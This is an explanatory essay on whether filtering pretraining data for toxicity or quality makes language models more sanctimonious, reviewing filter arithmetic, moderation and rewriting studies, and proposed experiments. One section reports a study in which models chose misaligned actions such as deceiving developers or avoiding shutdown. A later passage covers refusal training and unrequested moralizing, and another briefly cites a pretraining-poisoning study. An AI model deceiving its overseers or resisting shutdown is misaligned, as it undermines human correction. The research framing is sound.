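Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can process bad text in parts of its network that don't interfere with what it learns from good text. They prove a version of this for a much simpler mathematical model. If large models separate moral registers in a similar way, adding profane anger back to the corpus might teach a model to produce it on request without changing how it writes by default, but the experiments don't test this.

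The study measures performance rather than tone, mainly by testing how well a model predicts text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of synthetic educational writing. All of that text is clean, so accurately predicting what an angry tenant would write improves a model's score little or not at all. The models also had no post-training.

Despite this result, filtering should still help until developers have far more computing power. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the whole of Common Crawl would overtake training on data filtered with one standard set of filters, RefinedWeb's, at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They put the largest current training runs at around 5 × 10²⁶, 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. The 10³⁰ estimate is a long extrapolation, from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a pool of 240 trillion.

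If developers did stop filtering for quality, the balance between editorials, blogs and comments would return to roughly what it is on the web, and the corpus would regain much of the rough moral writing that FineWeb-Edu's filter discards. But they might still filter for toxicity. Mohri and colleagues didn't test a separate toxicity filter, and developers have reasons for using one that are unrelated to benchmark scores. A developer who dropped the quality filter and kept a blocklist like C4's would recover plain anger, sanctimony and plain argument, but not the profane complaints. Swearing would then matter more than it does now to which moral writing gets into the corpus.

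## How much can filtering change the mix of moral tones in a corpus?

A filter can greatly change the balance between civil sanctimony and profane moral anger while barely changing the corpus as a whole. The effect depends on how much of each kind the filter removes and how common each was before filtering. Nobody appears to have counted either kind in raw web text, so the calculations below mostly use invented figures to show what is possible.

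### The ratio and the share

Let R be the ratio of civil sanctimony to profane moral anger before filtering, s the removal rate for sanctimony, and a the removal rate for profane anger. The ratio after filtering is:

R × (1 − s) / (1 − a)

If a harsh filter removes 60% of the profane anger and 5% of the sanctimony, the ratio of sanctimony to profane anger rises by a factor of 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. If a mild filter removes 4% of the anger and 1% of the sanctimony, the ratio rises by a factor of only 0.99/0.96, or about 1.03.

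A factor of 2.4 does not mean that the corpus now has more than twice as much sanctimony. The table shows what happens if each register starts at 1% of the corpus and the filter removes nothing else.

| | Before | After the harsh filter | After the mild filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil sanctimony, share of corpus | 1.00% | 0.96% | 0.99% |
| Profane moral anger, share of corpus | 1.00% | 0.40% | 0.96% |
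| Ratio of sanctimony to profane anger | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.03 |

The harsh filter slightly reduces sanctimony, even as a share of the corpus. The ratio of sanctimony to anger rises only because the filter removes the anger. Sanctimony therefore makes up a larger share of the moral writing, but a model trained on the filtered corpus would be exposed to no more of it than one trained on the raw text.

Real filters also remove other text, which can raise sanctimony's share of the corpus. If a filter removes a fraction s of the sanctimonious text and a fraction t of the whole corpus, sanctimony's share changes by a factor of (1 − s)/(1 − t), so it grows whenever s is smaller than t. C4's word list removed 21% of the tokens. If it removed only 5% of the sanctimonious ones, sanctimony's share would rise from 1% to 1.2%. But the share of any other text with the same removal rate, such as recipes or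 plain moral argument, would rise by the same factor.

The ratio also leaves out plain moral anger. Suppose plain anger is three times as common as profane anger, and the harsh filter removes 5% of the plain anger. The ratio of sanctimony to all moral anger then rises by only about 17%. The filtered corpus will have far less anger relative to sanctimony only if plain anger is rare or is filtered out too.

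At a cutoff of 0.8, Perspective removes so little text overall that, if profane moral anger makes up 1% of web text, the filter can remove at most 13% of that anger. The ratio of polite sanctimony to profane moral anger can therefore rise by at most 15%.

Filters that discard more text aren't limited in this way, and the effects of successive filters multiply. FineWeb-Edu's quality filter raised the ratio of professional nonfiction to comment sections from 0.8 to 3.1, a factor of almost 4. If all the sanctimony were in editorials and all the profane anger in comments, that filter would shift the mix toward sanctimony more than the harsh toxicity filter does. People moralize in both editorials and comments, so the real effect must be smaller.

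### What filtering did to five million tweets

*The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz, 2024) comes closest to measuring how much filtering changes the mix of moral tones in real text. The study simulated stricter moderation on five million political tweets from a representative sample of American users. It removed every tweet above a given Perspective score and measured how far the meaning of the remaining collection had shifted. A revised working paper from March 2026 has the same main results.

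They first used a language model called BERTweet to turn each tweet into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Each embedding can be pictured as a point in a cloud, where tweets with similar meanings lie close together. Removing tweets can move the cloud's center or change how widely it spreads.

To compare the clouds before and after filtering, they used the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how little two probability distributions overlap. For distributions with densities p and q, it is:

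D = −ln ∫ √(p(x) q(x)) dx

The integral is 1 when the distributions are identical, which makes the distance 0, and it shrinks towards 0 as they separate. If both clouds have the bell shape of a multivariate normal distribution, the distance can be calculated from their centers and spreads:

D = ⅛ (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ ln [det Σ / √(det Σ₁ · det Σ₂)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the centers, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices that describe the spreads, and Σ is the average of the two matrices. The first term grows when the center moves, and the second grows when the spread changes. The formula in Habibi and colleagues' paper omits the logarithm, which must be a slip, because two identical clouds would then be at a distance of ½. *Cumulant-free closed-form formulas for some common (dis)similarities between densities* (2020) includes the logarithm.

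Removing tweets at random did not change the distance, but removing toxic ones increased it, and lower cutoffs increased it more. A cutoff of 0.8 removed 3% of the tweets, and 0.5 removed 10%. The distance reached about 20% of the maximum, which Habibi and colleagues estimated by removing the same number of tweets from the outer edge of the cloud.

They also sorted the tweets into 67 topics and deleted a few topics at random. Deleting four topics removed 6% of the tweets, twice as many as removing every tweet above 0.8, but shifted the collection about as far. The filter most affected insults against politicians, and it also removed many tweets about racism, Donald Trump and Black Lives Matter. About 96% of the increase in distance came from the change in spread, because the filter removed unusual tweets far from the center.

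Both the filter and the deletion of four topics produced a distance of about 0.7, but this number shouldn't be taken literally. A true distance of 0.7 would mean an overlap of about one half. The filtered collection still contains 97% of the original tweets, so its true distance from the original can't exceed −ln √0.97, or about 0.015. The larger figure must come from the bell-shape assumption or from some detail of the calculation. The comparison with deleted topics is more trustworthy because the same method produced both distances, but it is only a rough guide to the size of the filter's effect.

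### Toxic wording or toxic topics?

The loss of swearing and insults, which a moderator would want to remove anyway, doesn't seem to explain the whole shift. Habibi and colleagues tested this by using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to reword each tweet scoring above 0.5 so that it was less toxic, then replacing the originals with these versions. If toxic wording were the whole cause, rewording should have shifted the collection as much as deletion did. The shift was smaller, especially at lower cutoffs, where more of the tweets contained something besides an insult.

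The other test removed toxicity from the embeddings themselves. Habibi and colleagues compared highly toxic tweets with their rewritten versions, found the ten main directions in which the two differed, and removed those directions from the embeddings. Deleting toxic tweets still shifted the distribution of the adjusted embeddings, though somewhat less. Both tests rely on GPT-4o mini's rewrites, so they aren't fully independent, but a regression-based version of this test gave similar results.

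They conclude that toxic language isn't the only cause, and that the filter also removes topics people often discuss in toxic terms. The evidence supports that claim, but not the stronger one that topics rather than wording drive the change. For moral writing, the finding suggests that a filter can remove some of the writing about a subject along with a tone. If people swear about landlords more than about parks, filtering out text that contains swearing removes a larger share of the writing about landlords.

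We can't tell from the study whether the remaining tweets were more sanctimonious. The Bhattacharyya distance measures how much filtering changed the collection but not in which direction, so a filter that removed only sanctimony would also produce a positive distance. Nobody labelled the tweets by moral tone, either.

### From tweets to web pages

Political tweets probably contain much more moral anger than the web. Perspective scored 3% of them above 0.8, more than twenty times the share of web sentences it flagged in Stranisci and Hardmeier's test. The samples aren't strictly comparable, since the web sentences all name people. Still, a filter that noticeably changes the mix of tones in political tweets could easily have a negligible effect on a corpus full of product pages and manuals.

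Other differences could make the effect on web pages larger. A pretraining filter may delete a whole page because of one comment, whereas a moderator deletes one tweet and leaves the replies. Twitter had also removed some abuse before the researchers collected the tweets, so the study measures only the effect of additional filtering.

The tweets date from 2014 to early 2022, and their writers were addressing an audience that could reply. The sample has no long essays, sermons or advice columns, where writers have room to develop civil sanctimony. But Habibi and colleagues found the same pattern with Detoxify, with OpenAI's moderation service, and on German and Italian tweets, so the results don't depend on one scoring tool or on English.

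### Rewriting angry posts politely

Habibi and colleagues propose rewriting toxic text instead of removing it. GPT-4o mini reduced the average toxicity of the tweets it rewrote from 0.71 to 0.26. The embeddings of the rewrites and the originals had an average cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. This is limited evidence that the rewrites kept the original meaning, because embeddings of unrelated tweets can also be quite similar.

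A developer could do the same with a pretraining corpus, as Arnett and colleagues already do with toxic historical texts. Whether this would make the corpus more sanctimonious depends on the register of the rewrites. GPT-4o mini was instructed to make minimal changes that kept the original style and tone, such as replacing "so fucked up" with "so messed up". Rewriting the tenant's complaint this way would remove the profanity but keep the anger, without making the complaint more sanctimonious.

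The published rewrites don't always follow those instructions. One tweet, which scored 0.99, curses the Mexican government and calls its members pigs who are ruining a beautiful country. GPT-4o mini wrote instead that "they are all making poor choices, and it's upsetting to see them" ruin the country. The accusation is now close to the "It saddens me" of the sanctimonious landlord passage. Another, angrier rewrite still refers to "so-called Americans" who voted for something "racist" and "hateful", but replaces the obscenity at the end with "I strongly disagree with you".

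Habibi and colleagues print only five rewrites, too few to estimate how often anger turns into condescension. But even a small share would matter. In the earlier example, each register makes up 1% of the corpus. If a developer rewrote the 60% of profane anger that the harsh filter would have removed, and a quarter of those rewrites came out sanctimonious, sanctimony would rise from 1% to 1.15% of the corpus. Removing that anger instead would add no sanctimony, and its share would rise only to about 1.01%, because the corpus would be slightly smaller.

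In another of the printed examples, an antisemitic tweet mockingly thanks the Auschwitz museum for its "hospitality" and then curses Jews. The rewritten version keeps the thanks and replaces the curse with "I have strong feelings about this topic". The toxicity score presumably fell, but the tweet still expresses hatred in more polite words.

Defenders of rewriting can fairly reply that it preserves information that deletion destroys, and that better instructions would prevent much of this. Habibi and colleagues say that some posts aren't worth saving in any form. A developer who wanted to keep the anger could tell the model to change only the obscene words, then have people check a sample of the rewrites for condescension.

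### How much comment text reaches the corpus?

Much profane moral anger is probably in comment sections, so its share of the corpus depends partly on how many comments developers keep. In a security study, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl release for signs of known commenting software and found comments on 3.4% of them. This is probably an undercount, since the scan could miss sites that use their own commenting software.

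They then followed comments through the stages that turn a crawled page into training text, using the tools behind Dolma 3, a successor to Dolma. To measure the separate stages, they put short question-and-answer texts in the place of real comments. Each figure below is the share that survives a stage after passing the ones before it:

- Text extraction, which strips menus and other clutter from the page, kept 71.9%.
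- Rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses kept 28.8%.
- Filters for English kept 40.4%.
- A quality classifier kept 47.1%.

The last three stages together kept 5.5% of the inserted texts and 7.2% of natural comments. If extraction keeps natural comments at the same rate as the inserted texts, about 5% of the comments on crawled pages reach the corpus.

Comments may do no worse than other text, even though this loss looks severe. The full DCLM pipeline keeps only about 2% of what it starts with, and Graf and colleagues don't give a matching figure for pages without comments. Much of the loss also comes from the English filters, which presumably remove mostly pages in other languages. If English pages pass the other stages at the rates above, roughly 10% of the comments on them survive.

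None of the listed stages is a toxicity classifier, so nearly all of this loss happens without any judgement about abuse. Extraction alone could change the mix. If all profane anger were in comments, all sanctimony were in the main text, and extraction kept all the main text, the ratio of sanctimony to profane anger would rise by a factor of about 1.4 before any filtering. That case is extreme, but even a fraction of that shift would exceed the effect of the mild toxicity filter.

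The later stages filter whole pages rather than individual comments, so an angry comment and a sanctimonious one under the same article are kept or removed together, unless extraction drops one of them. These filters can remove one register at a higher rate than the other only if people use the two on different pages. A comment with swearing under a carefully edited newspaper report is more likely to reach the corpus than a swearing or moralizing comment on a page full of repeated links.

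### A direct test

Researchers could replace most of the invented figures with measured ones by labelling a sample of raw web text and running real filters over it.

A direct test would start with a random sample of Common Crawl passages, drawn before any filtering and including text that extraction would drop. At least two readers would assign each moral passage to one of the four registers, without knowing what any filter had done with it. Counting the passages in each register would show whether blunt moral anger and polite sanctimony are both common enough to matter.

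To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 4% removal rate from a 1% rate, the researchers would need about 420 passages in each register. If each register made up 1% of the text, they would have to read about 42,000 passages to find that many. With 100 passages in each register, they could clearly detect a gap as wide as 60% versus 5%.

A language model could save time by picking out passages that are likely to contain moral judgments, as long as people also read a random sample of the ones it rejected. The researchers shouldn't use a toxicity score for this step, because it would favor the angry passages that filters catch most easily and make the removal rate for anger look too high.

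They would then run several filters at the settings developers use: C4's word list, Dolma's classifier, Detoxify, HarmFormer, and the quality filters of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. If a filter removes whole pages, they would record whether it kept the page each passage came from.

Finally, they would compare the removal rates with topic held fixed. Suppose a filter removes 50% of passages about sexual abuse and 2% of passages about housing, whatever their tone. If 40% of the profane anger concerns abuse and the rest concerns housing, the filter removes about 21% of the anger. If 10% of the sanctimony concerns abuse and the rest concerns housing, it removes about 7% of the sanctimony. The filter then removes anger at about three times the rate of sanctimony, even though tone has no effect on what it removes.

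To avoid this mistake, the researchers would calculate removal rates within each topic, then average them using the same topic weights for every register. They could get the topic labels from Wettig and colleagues' classifiers, and use the format labels to correct for differences between editorials, blogs and comment sections in the same way.

The removal rates before correcting for topic would still matter, because they determine what a model trains on. If filters removed profane anger more often overall but not within topics, the corpus would still tilt towards sanctimony. Treating swearing more leniently would do little to correct this, so developers would have to change how their filters treat the topics that make people angry.

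## Do models trained on filtered text moralize more?

No published study appears to have measured preachiness, condescension or moral tone in models trained on differently filtered text. Several teams have trained such models, but they tested them for toxic language, refusals, unsafe choices or general ability. Their results show that filtering a corpus changes what a model writes, but not whether it makes the model more sanctimonious. A model that swears less could produce plain anger, careful argument or lectures instead.

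### Filtering and toxic output

The experiments from before 2025 used models that are very small by current standards. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 and three more on versions of C4 filtered with Perspective. Their cutoffs were far stricter than the usual 0.7 or 0.8. A cutoff of 0.2 kept 85% of the documents, 0.1 kept 57% and 0.05 kept 22%.

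Each model then generated 25 short texts for each prompt, and more in sets of 25 with no prompt. The table gives the chance that at least one text in a set of 25 scored about 0.5 or higher on Perspective.

| Training text | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| C4, cutoff 0.2 | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| C4, cutoff 0.1 | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| C4, cutoff 0.05 | 4% | 17% | 41% |

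Filtering made the models less toxic, but even the most heavily filtered one often continued a toxic prompt with toxic text. The prompt apparently determines much of a base model's tone. If the same is true of moral style, a filter should affect that style most when the prompt doesn't set the tone.

The models also became worse at predicting toxic text. Welbl and colleagues measured this by the loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity. With the strictest filter, the loss rose by 0.17 on the least toxic documents and by 0.9 on the most toxic. Since e^0.9 is about 2.5, the typical probability the model gave each word or word piece in the most toxic documents was about 2.5 times lower than without the filter. Such a model would be less likely to write the tenant's profane complaint unprompted, but the loss doesn't show what it would write instead.

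Human raters provided a closer measure of style by judging whether each continuation was consistent with its prompt in topic and style. The filtered models differed from the standard one by no more than 1%. If filtering had taught the models to follow angry prompts with moralizing, the raters should have found more mismatches. But the prompts were general web sentences, and a small shift in the continuations of the few that involved moral complaints could easily have gone unnoticed.

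The standard model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about women. It also raised the loss more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports a similar pattern for methods that alter a trained model instead of its training data. Using a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it writes multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets mentioning minority identities. These methods may therefore make some people's anger harder for a model to reproduce than other people's.

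Longpre and colleagues applied more ordinary Perspective cutoffs to a version of C4 without the word list. A cutoff of 0.9 removed 5% of the data, 0.7 removed 14% and 0.5 removed 24%. Stranisci and Hardmeier measured a much smaller loss, at most 0.13% at 0.8, presumably in part because they scored single sentences instead of documents. Their figures can therefore understate how much of a corpus Perspective removes.

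Models trained on more strictly filtered text generated less toxic text but were also worse at recognizing it, even after training on that task. Average question-answering performance fell by 2.7% at the strictest cutoff, although having less training data may explain some of the drop.

Quality filters had the opposite effect, making the models better at recognizing toxic text and more likely to generate it. This is evidence against a simple version of the claim, that polished text produces a polite model. Books may be part of the reason, since they scored high for quality but contained more profanity than other sources. Removing them from the Pile lowered a combined measure of toxic output by about 6%. But books can't fully explain the effect, because models trained without the highest-quality pages also generated more toxic text.

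### Leaving toxic text in

More recent work suggests that a model's tone before post-training can be a poor guide to its tone afterwards. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised 4chan's share of the data from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training two models at each level.

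They expected the toxic posts to give the models a clearer internal concept of toxicity. A language model represents a text as a long list of numbers, and many concepts correspond roughly to directions in the space of those numbers. When a model has more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues measure how entangled concept i is with the others by its largest overlap:

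Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over every other concept j

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length 1, so the value is 0 if concept i is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. Li and colleagues found that a rare pattern in a toy model became less entangled when they added more examples of it. The evidence from real models was less direct. A simple classifier using the models' internal numbers identified toxic text about one percentage point more accurately when 4chan posts made up 25% of the corpus.

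Li and colleagues then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives Perspective scores, from 0 to 100, for the models' responses to prompts from ToxiGen, a set of texts about minority groups. Steering shifts a model's internal numbers away from the toxicity direction as it writes. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to favor the better one in each pair.

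| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan started out more toxic but became less toxic than the other model under every treatment. Strong steering also harmed its general ability to predict text more, and steering became less effective when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data. Still, the reversal makes it harder to infer an assistant's manner from its training data. A filter that made a base model more sanctimonious could leave the finished assistant less sanctimonious, if the same post-training worked better on the filtered model.

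The experiment also suggests that a filter could cause sanctimony indirectly. Suppose a model trained on filtered text has seen so little swearing that its directions for toxicity and open anger overlap by 0.8. Moving it one unit away from toxicity would also move it 0.8 units away from anger. In a second model that had seen more examples, the overlap might be 0.3, and the same step would move it only 0.3 units away from anger. Post-training against toxicity could then discourage the tenant's plain complaint in the first model while barely affecting it in the second. This is speculative, since Li and colleagues didn't look for an anger direction, and 4chan posts are a poor substitute for justified complaints.

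### Adding moral lessons to the corpus

Researchers have also added moral instruction to the pretraining corpus, which could make a model preachy more directly than removing anger would. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 to 5 for harm. They used Llama 3.1 to rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3 as material that explained why their content was sensitive, and to turn pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant politely refuses a harmful request and explains what is wrong with it. The model then rewrote these dialogues as articles for a dataset called Moral Education, with instructions to present each as a "moral lesson, ethical guideline, or educational content".

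Many of the other rewrites address schoolchildren. The prompts ask for a teacher's script, a conversation between a parent and child, or a talk that ends with an uplifting call to action. In one example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent calls the child "sweetie" and explains that everyone deserves kindness. The tone suits a child, but an adult who asked about the history of lynching might find it condescending. The rewritten pages alone total more than 100 billion tokens, so a model could plausibly learn the tone along with the lesson.

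Maini and colleagues tested safety instead. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, gave them ordinary post-training, and fine-tuned them on math problems, because even harmless extra training can weaken a model's refusals. After this fine-tuning, a model trained on the raw corpus complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. Training only on pages with a score of 0 raised the rate to 43.8%. Adding the rewritten pages to these safe pages lowered it to 33.6%, also adding the refusal dialogues lowered it to 25.1%, and then adding Moral Education lowered it to 20.0%. The moral lessons apparently made the models safer in this test, which gives developers a reason to use them even if they also make models a little preachy.

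Their helpfulness test can't detect unwanted moralizing. They gave the models 300 harmless requests on controversial or harmful-sounding subjects, and GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer complied or refused. It counted almost any relevant attempt to help as helpful, so a useful answer followed by an unwanted moral lesson could earn the best grade. The paper's introduction mentions a modest rise in unnecessary refusals, but its results section reports no apparent downside.

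*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons, but varied when the models first saw them. One model saw them from the start, others saw them after training on safe text alone for 20% or 60% of pretraining, and another never saw them. With ordinary text generation, the base models introduced to them at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one trained only on safe text was the least safe.

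Starting at 0% or 20%, which gave the models more moral instruction, also made them slightly more willing to answer harmless requests. This is mildly reassuring, but the judge graded compliance the same way as before, and a model can lecture the user while complying.

Sam and colleagues note as a limitation that models that started seeing the added text earlier also saw more of it. This would be useful for studying preachiness, because the four models received increasing amounts of moral instruction. Researchers with access to them could have people rate the models' answers for condescension without training anything new.

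### Labelling angry text instead of deleting it

A developer who wants a polite model can keep angry text in the training data. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) describes conditional training, which labels undesirable text instead of removing it. A scoring function rates each sentence or line, and the developer puts a "good" marker before those that score at or above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model learns to predict the words that follow each marker. When people use the model, the software puts the "good" marker at the start of its input.

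The case for this method is that deleting text wastes material a model could learn from. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a later thesis, argues that removing all undesirable text severely limits a model's abilities, and that developers should keep it in the data and apply human preferences during pretraining.

Conditional training could preserve a model's knowledge of profane moral anger, but it wouldn't necessarily change its default style. A perfectly trained model that starts with the "good" marker writes text in the same proportions as the "good" part of the corpus, which is exactly the part a filter with the same scoring function and threshold would have kept. If the scoring function marks the tenant's complaint as bad and the sanctimonious passage as good, the default output will shift toward sanctimony and away from blunt anger, as it would after filtering.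 To avoid this, a developer would have to change the scores, for example by also marking condescension as bad.

Labels don't always work well, either. Li and colleagues tested a related method that begins each text with a sentence stating whether the text is toxic. This lowered the toxicity score from 41.4 to 19.0 on ToxiGen, but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts.

### Do effects of the corpus survive post-training?

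The best evidence that models trained on filtered text can moralize more comes from a study of how models expect AI systems to behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models. One learned from unfiltered web text. For another, they used a blocklist to remove most pages about AI and about menacing nonhuman minds such as HAL 9000, then repeated some of the remaining pages to match the size of the unfiltered corpus. The last two learned from unfiltered text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving either well or badly.

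Tice and colleagues gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. Before post-training, the model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on filtered text chose it 31% of the time. The rate was 9% for the model trained with added examples of good behavior and 51% for the one trained with added examples of bad behavior.

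All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model with good examples chose it 9% of the time. The gap shrank from 36 points to 25, so about 70% of it remained, though the prompts used before and after post-training weren't identical.

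A corpus can therefore affect a model's behavior even after substantial post-training. But the model with bad examples ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may have become easier to correct, as Li and colleagues found with toxicity. The direction of an effect in a base model doesn't reliably predict its direction in the assistant.

An ordinary toxicity filter is also unlikely to have such a large effect. The added documents closely matched the test, with about 2,800 good examples for each of the 2,671 scenarios in one part of it. They also reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6% on scenarios for which the team had written no documents. But adding thousands of stories about AI systems making a particular kind of choice is a much stronger intervention than raising sanctimony's share of the web text from 1% to 1.2%.

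The documents also described AI systems, whereas sanctimonious editorials are usually about people. A model acting as an AI assistant may learn its manner mainly from text about assistants, including complaints about preachy ones and copies of their answers. If so, filtering out angry comments about landlords could change how the base model writes a letter to a newspaper but barely affect how the assistant talks.

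Timing may also matter. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the good examples only in the last tenth of base-model training. The text that developers choose for that stage could influence moral style more than the much larger number of web pages that a toxicity filter handles earlier.

### How post-training could cause preachiness by itself

Developers train assistants on refusals. The conversations Tice and colleagues used included 150,000 safety examples, about 7% of the total. If many refusals explain why a request is wrong, a model may learn to explain right and wrong in borderline cases too, and then when nobody has asked.

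The preferences of the people who rate answers could have a larger effect. Suppose that, between two otherwise equal answers, raters choose the one with a moral reminder 55% of the time. In the usual mathematical model of preference training, this gives the reminder a reward advantage of r = ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The ideal trained model multiplies the odds of adding a reminder by exp(r/β), where β controls how closely training holds the model to its original behavior. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4. A model that used to add a reminder to 10% of its answers would then add one to about 45%. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, but a slight preference among raters can still make reminders much more frequent.

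Post-training is a simpler explanation than filtering because it acts directly on the assistant's answers and doesn't depend on anger being common on the web. But nobody appears to have measured how much preachiness it causes, either. Post-training can also reduce preachiness, since developers such as Anthropic say they don't want their models to moralize. The two explanations are compatible, since a filter might leave a model poor at distinguishing anger from abuse, and post-training might then suppress both.

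### What would separate the two causes?

The most useful evidence would come from giving the same moral prompts to a model at every stage of its training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) uses this approach to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Some of its items ask whether the narrator of a first-person story acted wrongly. The researchers write a verdict as the assistant's reply, add either a user's confident opinion or a neutral remark, and measure how far the model's answer shifts. The neutral remark shows how much of the shift comes just from continuing the conversation.

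The two explanations of preachiness predict different results:

| Comparison | If filtering is the cause | If post-training is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Base models from filtered and unfiltered text | The filtered one is more sanctimonious | No difference |
| The same model before and after post-training | Little change | Sanctimony increases |
| Assistants from both corpora, same post-training | The filtered one is more sanctimonious | No difference |
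| One base model, with and without refusals and ratings | Little difference | More sanctimony with them |

A difference that appeared only between the finished assistants would point to an interaction, such as the overlap between anger and toxicity described above.

### A decisive experiment

To test the claim properly, researchers would train models on at least four corpora of equal size, drawn from the same web pages:

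1. An unfiltered corpus, cleaned of menus, duplicates and pages in other languages but not checked for toxicity.
2. A filtered corpus, made by running a toxicity filter at a setting developers really use.
3. A control corpus, from which the researchers remove as much text as the filter did, on the same topics and of similar length, but without regard to tone.
4. A restored corpus, made by returning only the profane moral anger to the filtered one.

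The control is necessary because toxicity filters also remove pages about certain topics, and a model might change its moral style because it had read less about racism or sexual abuse. If the filtered model became more sanctimonious than both the unfiltered and control models, tone would be the likelier reason. If restoring the profane moral anger then reduced the sanctimony, the increase would be due to the loss of that anger in particular. The researchers should replace removed pages with new ones from a larger pool, since repeating old pages would add another difference between the models.

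Each base model would then go through two versions of post-training, one using only ordinary helpful answers and the other adding refusals and human preference ratings. The researchers would save the models before post-training and after each stage of it.

The prompts should include complaints like the tenant's, moral dilemmas, and everyday requests with no moral question in them, such as how to bleed a radiator. Any moralizing in reply to the everyday requests is unsolicited. Base models don't answer questions reliably, so the researchers could instead have them continue a letter or blog post from a first sentence that doesn't set the tone.

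At least two people would rate each reply without knowing which model wrote it. They would assign it to one of the four moral registers or to none, and record whether it contained moral self-praise, condescension or condemnation without a reason. The criteria Becker and colleagues gave language models could help pick out moralizing replies for closer reading, but they also cover plain moral argument, so people would still have to judge the tone. Raters may be able to tell a rambling base model from an assistant, but this does little harm as long as they can't tell which corpus the model was trained on.

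If 10% of one model's replies were sanctimonious and 15% of another's, the researchers would need about 680 replies from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to train several models on each corpus, however many replies they collected, because two models trained on the same text with different random starting points may differ in tone.

Using small models would make this feasible. Each of Li and colleagues' runs took under 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or at most 192 chip-hours. Five runs on each of the four corpora would take less than 4,000 chip-hours before post-training, compared with about 20,000 for one of Tice and colleagues' models. But a model with one billion parameters may write moral replies too clumsy for anyone to code. Researchers would probably have to repeat the comparison between the filtered and control corpora with larger models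 before drawing conclusions about the assistants people use.
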